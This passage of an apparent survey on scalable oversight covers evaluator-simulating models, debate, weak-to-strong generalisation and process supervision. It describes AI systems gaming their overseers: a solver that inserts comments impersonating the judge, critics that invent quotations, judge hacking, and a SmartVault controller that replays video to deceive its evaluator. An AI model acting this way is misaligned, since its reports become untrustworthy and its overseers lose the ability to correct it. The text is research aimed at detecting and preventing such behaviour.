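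The second theorem covers the best case for this defence, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Training may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training strategy does not favour some robustly capable models over others. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with a goal of matching the evaluator. With perfect feedback, the same answers are best for both goals throughout training, so a model with either goal is fully capable there. The two models answer differently only on new questions that the evaluator gets wrong, such as those about programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

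### What the theorems assume

The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, as the word "may" indicates. It implies that a developer cannot be certain of getting an honest model, but it does not estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one.

The proof relies mainly on indifference, the assumption that a training strategy may return any model that performs perfectly in training. The simulator performs perfectly, so the strategy may return it. Real training methods, however, have an inductive bias and don't choose evenly among the models that fit. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a method that in fact always produced translators would still count as indifferent if nobody had reason to expect this. A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by finding such a reason, for instance an argument that a particular regulariser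 favours translation.

The theorems also assume that the developers and the model share one set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This leaves out the mismatch between human and machine concepts that Christiano and colleagues consider central. The assumption makes the negative result more striking, since the simulator remains possible even when no translation between concepts is needed. But the theorems therefore can't show whether translating or simulating is simpler, because that depends on how much the concepts differ.

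The impossibility result applies to feedback that depends only on the model's behaviour. It does not cover rewarding or penalising what happens inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal workings, as a possible source of feedback. The first theorem also assumes that the model's answers affect only its reward. An approval-seeking policy that tampers with the camera breaks this assumption, so the theorem has little bearing on the policy with the most to gain from influencing its evaluator.

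### Experiments with easy training questions

None of this settles what ordinary training does, because the theorems leave room for an inductive bias towards honesty. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether language models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones. They compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions: one given easy examples, one given hard examples and one given none. Their measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that the easy ones provided:

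supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

Hase and colleagues used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia questions that require several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In their main experiments with Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, the recovered share was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty. On the college questions, it stayed near 100% for Llama-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

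The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade test questions recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. Label reliability also mattered. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results than hard data on hard college questions once error rates reached about 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. This supports discarding questions that people can't label reliably, even if a developer cares only about performance on hard questions.

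Hase and colleagues think that the few easy examples brought out knowledge of college science the models already had, perhaps by encouraging them to answer according to an internal representation of truth. They found that trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results, so the easy examples did more than teach the format of the test. They couldn't rule out that some test questions had appeared in the models' original training data.

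A developer can also train an evaluator on easy questions and let it judge answers to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes this approach. The evaluator either picks the best of several answers or supplies the reward for further training. This requires no human labels on the hard tasks but depends on good labels for the easy ones. If the evaluator has learned what people would approve, the model it trains will be under the same pressure as the SmartVault's planner to find the evaluator's mistakes.

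### Experiments with unreliable teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied nearly the opposite situation, in which the labels contain many systematic mistakes. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers, used its predictions on new questions as labels, and trained a larger model on these labels. The small model stands for a human evaluator and the large one for a more capable AI. To see how far the student surpassed its teacher, they compared it with a copy of the large model trained on correct answers:

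performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

A student that copies its teacher perfectly recovers none of the gap. Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task most like the training of real assistants.

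Burns and colleagues also measured how much of this shortfall came from copying. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 80%. The student must then have copied a wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, or at least a third of the teacher's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy, so the students had copied some mistakes.

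Copying increased during training. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which a developer supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

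Copying fell when the loss included a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. For the largest student and the weakest teacher, the term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It mainly made the student copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes. On some datasets it helped little or did harm.

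Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if it continues, but Burns and colleagues give a reason it may not. A large language model may have no ready-made representation of a smaller model's mistakes, whereas a superhuman model will probably have a very good one of human mistakes. Copying the evaluator may therefore be much easier for future models than it was in these experiments. Training on human text may also have made the correct answers unusually easy to bring out.

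*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some of these observations a theoretical basis. It derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and on its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The main limits come from the quality of the teacher and from the training objective, so the paper recommends starting with an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and not training the student for too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions the student's improvement over its teacher is at least as large as the disagreement between them. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the two never disagree, so the result doesn't guarantee any improvement.

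### Whether the tests separate truth from belief

An experiment can tell a translator from a simulator only if it includes questions that the experimenter can grade correctly but the simulated evaluator would get wrong. The tests by Hase and colleagues contain few such questions. People wrote the answer keys, so a model that predicts what a well-informed examiner would mark as correct does as well as one that reports the truth. Good results are evidence that the model isn't simulating someone who knows only third-grade science. But Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to questions nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

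The experiments by Burns and colleagues separate the truth from what the small teacher model believes, because the correct answers are available where that model is wrong. They are good evidence that training on mistaken labels needn't produce a perfect copy of the labeller. However, people know the correct answers, so a student might reject the small model's mistakes by predicting what a competent person would say. It would then fail wherever competent people are wrong.

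Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes an experiment closer to the original problem. People who know little French take a model that has learned to predict both English and French text, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check its answers about grammar and the literal meaning of words, but not about tone. The model uses tone to predict what comes next, so it has some knowledge of tone. The experiment tests whether training on grammar and literal meaning also leads the model to report tone accurately.

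Sarcastic sentences would make the test more discriminating. Someone with only a dictionary might think that a sarcastic compliment was sincere, so a simulator of that person would say the speaker was pleased, while a translator would report the sarcasm. A fluent French speaker who wasn't involved in the training could mark the answers. Even so, the experiment couldn't distinguish a translator from a model that simulates fluent speakers. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed the generalisation of honest behaviour from easy to hard questions as future empirical work.

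### What clean labels do to the six policies

On a clean dataset, all six policies can match the translator's answers, so the defence excludes none of them. The plain simulator copies an evaluator who is always right. The best-inference and assisted-evaluator simulators reach the same answers using more knowledge than they need, and the check-passing simulator has no extra checks to satisfy. A switching policy can translate on every question simple enough to enter the training set and simulate the evaluator on the rest. An approval-seeking policy gives accurate answers because they win approval. The defence does remove the reward for copying errors, and an existing bias towards translation can then determine which policy the model learns.

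Filtering can also remove useful evidence. Flaw number 9 fools the onlooker, so a developer who distrusts the onlooker might delete the question. But a label from the operator, a stronger evaluator, would count against the plain simulator. If the plain simulator gave that label a probability of 1/32, keeping the question would add 5 bits to its loss, while a question that every policy answers correctly adds almost nothing.

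## Strengthening the evaluator through amplification and debate

The operator's label on flaw number 9 counts against the plain simulator because the operator knows which flaw the plan exploits and the onlooker doesn't. A developer can look for evaluators who know more and have them produce as many of these labels as possible, instead of deleting the questions that fool an onlooker. Christiano and colleagues examined three ways of doing this. Each rules out a simulator that survived the previous one but leaves a more sophisticated failure in its place.

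### Labels from the person who staged the attack

The operator doesn't have to be smarter than the onlookers. An onlooker who checks three of the hundred software flaws at random has a 3% chance of finding the one the operator chose. Over 1,000 staged attacks, a model that only simulates the onlooker would get about 970 labels wrong, which would add 4,850 bits to its loss at the earlier figure of 5 bits per wrong label. Developers could also use a few such labels to choose between two reporters that already fit the ordinary data. Or they could record what kind of evaluator gave each label.

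The operator's plan to tamper uses only ideas that the onlooker would understand if somebody explained them, so the best-inference simulator can recognise it. Perfect inference over everything a person could think of would take far too much computation. But in the counterexample that Christiano and colleagues describe, the simulator misses the tampering only when the predictor misses it too. The direct translator is then also wrong, so the training set no longer contains any label that favours the translator over the simulator.

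### Labels from an operator with AI assistants

To catch the best-inference simulator, the operator needs concepts the onlooker lacks. AI assistants could supply them by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". For example, an operator who has learned about the transistor effect can use it to stage a theft. A simulator that reasons only with the old concepts will report that nothing happened and get the label wrong.

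Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and as capable as their compute budget allows. Even then, explaining what a predictor knows may take far more computation than training it, as with protein folding. They call this counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science". They want a defence that needs only a little more computation than training the same system without one. If training the undefended system takes 100 units of computation, and assistants able to explain everything it knows would take 1,000, a developer limited to 110 gets an operator who understands only part of what the predictor knows. The assisted-evaluator simulator fits all of this operator's labels but fails on questions about the part the operator doesn't understand.

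This counterexample needs only one important kind of knowledge that is easier to learn than to explain, though science may be an easier way to gain other kinds.

### Imitative generalisation and ontology mismatch

If gradient descent finds knowledge so efficiently, people might use it to improve their own picture of the world. Imitative generalisation is a speculative way to do this. Let Δ be a proposed change to what a person believes, such as a page of new facts about transistors. A model learns to predict what forecasts the person, helped by AI assistants, would make after accepting Δ. A search then looks for the change that leads to the best forecasts of what the camera recorded. In simplified form, it maximises

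Σᵢ log P_H(vᵢ | sᵢ, Δ)

where sᵢ is the start of video i together with the actions taken, vᵢ is what the camera showed next, and P_H is the probability that a person who accepted Δ would give it. For example, if the belief that cameras fail at random gives a flicker a probability of 1/8, and the page about transistors gives it 1/2, the page gains 2 bits on that video. Nobody has to discover the transistor effect in a laboratory first. The operator adopts the winning change, stages attacks with it and labels the results, including attacks that the assisted-evaluator simulator can't recognise because science hadn't reached them within the budget.

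The plan depends on words such as "diamond" and "thief" keeping their old meanings after the change. In the worst case, the picture of the world that predicts best contains no such things. It might consist of billions of numbers attached to points in space, and a person who adopted it could predict every pixel without being able to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.

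They compared the person's position to that of someone who receives the program that runs our universe. Working out its rules from scratch might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. Finding which parts of the program correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years, because the right correspondence could be obvious once somebody had hit on it. They wanted a procedure that recognises the right correspondence for any predictor, but did not have one. A developer who searches only for a correspondence that fits people's labels may find the human simulator again. They concluded that developers had to combine better data with a regulariser or some other bias towards translation.

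### Iterated amplification

The assistants in this argument have to come from somewhere, and training them on a person's approval would recreate the original problem. Iterated amplification builds them out of tasks small enough for a person to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described the procedure roughly as follows:

1. A person does many small tasks, and a model learns to imitate the person.
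2. The person takes on a larger task, splits it into parts, gives the parts to the model and combines its answers.
3. A new model learns to imitate the whole team, so that it does in one go what the person did with helpers.
4. The person uses the new model as the helper for still larger tasks, and the cycle repeats.

If the person always splits a task into three subtasks, the first model stands in for one person, the second for a team of four, and the third for a team of thirteen. The tenth stands in for 29,524 people, each doing a small part of the task. But each training example requires at most one person's work and three answers from the previous model.

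Each model in this sequence learns to predict what a person with helpers would say, so the procedure aims to produce a simulator of an assisted evaluator. The procedure's safety depends on how much the person and helpers would know. Their answers leave out anything they could never work out through small, understandable tasks, even if a predictor trained on video has learned it.

### The debate game

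*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the evaluator by rewarding an AI for finding mistakes. Two AI agents receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against each other many times.

The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story while the opponent needs only one part that fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent writes a large change to a program and a critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The agent traces the function step by step, and the critic objects that one step misdescribes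 a library. The agent points to the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

Irving and colleagues supported the claim with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking one written proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

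Debate can let a judge decide claims that are too complex to check directly. Suppose an agent claims that the first player in a board game can force a win within 20 moves, with 10 options at every move. The judge can't check all 10²⁰ possible games, but if the agent plays first against an opposing agent, the judge only has to look at the final board. With perfect play on both sides, the agent who was right about the claim wins. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the correct decision, and finds that even complex tasks need only a few human judgements.

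### Obfuscated arguments

Perfect play may take more computation than any debater has. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, debaters had exploited ambiguous wording by deciding late in the debate what an early statement had meant. Under the revised rules, a copy of the debater is saved at each statement, and the opponent can question it later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it can't adapt its meaning in response. In theory, this rule extends the power of debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

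They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that neither side knows how to find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody knows how to factor, although a quick test shows it is composite. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X, and also that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number. The opponent can therefore only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

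Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more, because for every one they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. In their method, the debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this with new subclaims. Before long, the debater is either defending something true or has asserted enough false statements to derive almost anything from them.

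An honest argument can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks ten at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking enough steps to be confident would make the debate unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their proofs and have a model trained to imitate a person check every line.

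This limits what debate can extract from a model. A physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because of intuition built up over thousands of problems, but still be unable to give a layperson an argument they can check step by step. A network may have acquired much of its knowledge in a similar way. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only answers with a proof that the debaters can produce and check themselves. These problems belong to the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano expected the difficulty to affect iterated amplification as well.

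### Two repairs and what they assume

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, even though the judge checks only a small part of it. For the change to the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works and answering any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. If the length of the written argument grows with the cube of the length of the AI's own computation, for example, a computation of 1,000 steps requires an argument of a billion steps.

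Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to avoid writing out the whole argument. A prover splits the question into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims, but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process with that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover earns points mainly by correctly naming the direction of the estimator's errors, in proportion to the size of each error, and the estimator loses as many points as the prover gains.

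Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The conclusion needs all ten, so its probability is 0, while each subclaim has a probability of 90%. The prover must then find a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. Nine of the ten are true, and for those the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without locating the flaw.

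This protects the judge from false arguments, but some true ones also lose. An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim in its own argument and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims being true, an error in any one can overturn it, so ρ is 10.

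The difference matters because the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With five levels, this is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator has to keep its errors below this payoff, and the bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the error, which is a factor of about 17 million when ρ is 4 and a trillion when ρ is 10. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in an earlier version's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

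Prover-estimator debate thus deals with obfuscation by giving up on fragile arguments. The loss depends on how many true answers have a robust argument, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't have one. The method also has little experimental support so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to play the game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still present their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

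All of these proofs assume that the person answers the smallest questions correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which looks for a debate protocol that suits each problem, likewise represents human judgement as an oracle that the judge and debaters can query for answers. But people make mistakes on small questions too, and a debater who can predict these mistakes has a reason to steer the debate towards them, just as the SmartVault's planner searches for plans that its evaluator misjudges.

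### Experiments with untrained debaters

The first tests of debate with language models used reading comprehension. Julian Michael describes the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. They argue for different answers to a question and can show the judge verified quotations from the story. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody argues the other side.

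With this design, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges, compared with answering without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. But the debaters' main advantage was a text that the judge couldn't see, and a quotation can reveal a hidden fact much more easily than it can convey a skill. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text, and on those, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

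Newer experiments suggest when an untrained debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge a stronger model's answers, with and without a critic. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their post on the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds that the judge must also be above a certain level of ability. Debate improved on consultancy in all three pairings that met this condition, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Claude Opus 4.5. Criticism is useful to a judge only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge can follow the criticism.

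Debate may help people more reliably than it helps models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges picked the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy made no significant difference. When several people judged together with weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

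The improvement is real, but the single judges were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges brought no significant gain.

None of these debaters had learned from the judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (2024) selected better arguments only during the debate, and the debaters in the two 2026 studies only followed instructions. These experiments can test whether a debate informs an evaluator, but not whether repeatedly rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to predict which misleading arguments the evaluator will accept.

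### Experiments that train against the judge

A model trained against a judge with no opponent soon finds the judge's mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models judging school mathematics without worked examples were easy to exploit in this way. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so a developer couldn't have caught them by filtering out strange text.

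*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training debaters can make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned by debating against themselves about reading-comprehension questions. But they had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment didn't test whether debate makes a model choose the right answer.

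Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did test this, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model played both a solver and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If the solver won a share r of the votes, its reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

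When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the solver trained with a critic, it didn't develop these habits, and the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Kenton and colleagues compared the best accuracy on new problems with that of a solver rewarded using the correct answers.

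| Source of the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the solver also stayed near its best accuracy as training continued. That stability is probably the more useful result, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

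The critic learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training for debate will teach the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and hardly ever conceded, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations, but letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In concurrent work they discuss, the solver also became more accurate, while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

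In two smaller experiments in the same study, Kenton and colleagues varied what they rewarded the critic for. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could recognise errors that it couldn't easily get the judge to accept, though this may be partly because the judge's votes were noisy or hard to change.

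They also trained on only a fifth of the problems, and found that the skill of pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical knowledge is more specific. If that holds elsewhere, a usable model of the evaluator may be quicker to learn than the task itself, as someone worried about simulators would expect.

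These results are the best evidence so far that debate can still work when debaters are trained against a judge. However, they come from mathematics with checkable answers, and the judge and debaters were much more alike than a person and a superhuman model would be.

### Which policies a stronger evaluator rules out

Training penalizes the plain simulator of an onlooker whenever the operator's label corrects the onlooker. It penalizes the best-inference simulator whenever assistants or debaters introduce an idea that the simulator lacks and the stronger evaluator uses it to give the right label. How strongly training pushes against either policy depends on how often such labels occur. For example, a debate that never reaches the transistor effect produces no label that penalizes a simulator for lacking that idea.

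A model that simulates the assisted evaluator fits the training labels because it predicts the process that produces them. If that process were always right, including on the questions that matter after training, simulating it would do no harm through wrong answers. Obfuscated arguments, ontology mismatch and the judges' remaining mistakes are reasons to doubt that any practical process is always right.

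Predicting the process might instead take too much computation. If replaying a debate or the work of 29,524 people takes more computation than translating the predictor's knowledge, training might settle on the translator. But a simulator only has to produce the final verdict, and there may be shortcuts to it. Iterated amplification depends on such shortcuts, because each round trains one model to give a whole team's answer with a fraction of the team's computation, so a developer who uses it can't also count on the team being hard to predict.

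A check-passing simulator survives if it can predict the criticisms the evaluator will hear and choose an answer that withstands them. A switching policy can translate where the assistants can follow and simulate the evaluator elsewhere.

An opponent prevents an approval-seeking policy from using some of the easiest ways to mislead the judge, as the solver's abandoned impersonations show. But debate rewards both sides for winning the judge's approval, so an approval-seeking debater will be honest only where honesty is the best way to win.

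## Supervising the steps of the work instead of the result

A judge who has followed a debate still gives a verdict on a finished answer, and training then reinforces whatever produced that answer. This is outcome-based supervision, which trains a system on its final results. A developer can instead use process-based supervision, which trains the system on the individual steps of its work. Those steps must be simple enough for the evaluator to understand.

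Suppose a model has to work out the price of four notebooks at £3 each, with £2 off the total. It calculates 4 × 3 as 11, takes off 1 instead of 2, and arrives at £10, which is correct. An evaluator who sees only the price rewards the whole solution, while one who reads the steps penalises the multiplication.

Researchers use "process supervision" for two different changes to training. One is grading each reasoning step for correctness, as in the notebook example. The other is basing the reward for each step only on the evaluator's approval of that step, so that later events don't affect it. A developer can make either change without the other, and the two have very different effects on a policy that plans several steps ahead to win approval.

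### The argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, set out the general argument in *The spectrum* (2022). They point out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it, without having seen similar results turn out well. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. People could trust an AI system in the same way if its designers split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own and supervised each one.

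A process-based system for answering questions might contain one network that writes web searches, another that picks out relevant extracts and another that summarises them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback. An outcome-based system would train a single network to turn questions into answers. WebGPT falls in between, because it keeps the separate stages but learns whichever searches lead to highly rated answers. If people preferred answers built on one-sided sources, such a system would learn to search for them.

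Ought gives two reasons to supervise the process instead of the outcome. Some outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as whether a forecast about a vaccine turns out to be right decades later. A system trained on outcomes also has an incentive to game how they are measured, for instance by compromising sensors.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure toward training on results. Developers can nearly always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together for that measure, but the parts then no longer have separate jobs that a person could check. In both image recognition and language processing, end-to-end training replaced earlier structured systems.

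### Grading each step of a solution

Mathematics suits step-by-step grading because people can check each line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues distinguished final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the steps. The notebook solution has a trace error but no final-answer error. They found that outcome-based feedback achieves low final-answer error with fewer labels, but that low trace error requires process-based feedback or an approximation of it. As a general rule, they recommended outcome-based feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise.

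Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with being the first to show that a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps, improves mathematical reasoning.

To train such a network, people read a model's solution and look for the first significant error, which *AutoPRM* (2024) describes as a step that is wrong, or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless someone revises it. Steps before the error count as correct, and steps after it count as incorrect. The trained network then gives each new step a probability of being free of error. In the version described in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so one bad step can give a low score to a solution whose final answer looks right.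 For example, ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to about 13%.

These experiments measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model is reasoning correctly or predicting which steps the grader will accept. School mathematics has few steps that a careful person would misjudge, so these tests, like the easy training questions, can hardly distinguish the two.

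Grading steps makes some mistakes easier to catch, since a person who can't judge a long proof as a whole may be able to check each line. But if a grader is right about 99% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it still misjudges at least one step in about 18% of 20-step solutions. Training can then favour solutions that contain such a step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also treats learned step graders as open to gaming. The problem probably gets worse on harder material. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step graders typically do badly on problems harder than those in two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH.

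### Rewarding a step only for its own approval

Even when every step is graded, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step for the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore earn more reward by taking a step that makes its overseer easier to fool later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that removes this incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

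Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the action the model takes there, and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

where E is the average over what may happen next and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything inside the brackets and adds a forecast in its place:

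r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the model can still learn long plans because the overseer approves of steps that seem likely to help later.

For example, suppose the SmartVault's controller acts in two steps and the overseer scores each from 0 to 1. The controller can start by locking a skylight, which scores 0.6, or by recording a minute of video of the diamond, which looks harmless and scores 0.5. If it locks the skylight, it then fights off the thief, which looks alarming on camera for a few seconds and scores 0.7. If it makes the recording, it can then play the video to the camera while the thief leaves with the diamond, and the deceived overseer gives a score of 1. With γ set to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning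 compares totals of 1.3 and 1.5 and favours the recording. MONA compares only the first-step scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so it favours the skylight. The later score of 1 does not reinforce making the recording, even though the overseer never notices the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues express this with the kind of causal diagram that Friedl and colleagues used for their impossibility theorems. A model has an incentive to control a variable if arrows in the diagram lead from its action through that variable to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later situation and every later reward. In MONA, they run only through the result of the current step and the overseer's approval of it. The model therefore still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step, and the theorem does not rule this out.

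### Tests in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to encourage schemes of two or more steps. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so any difference in results came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

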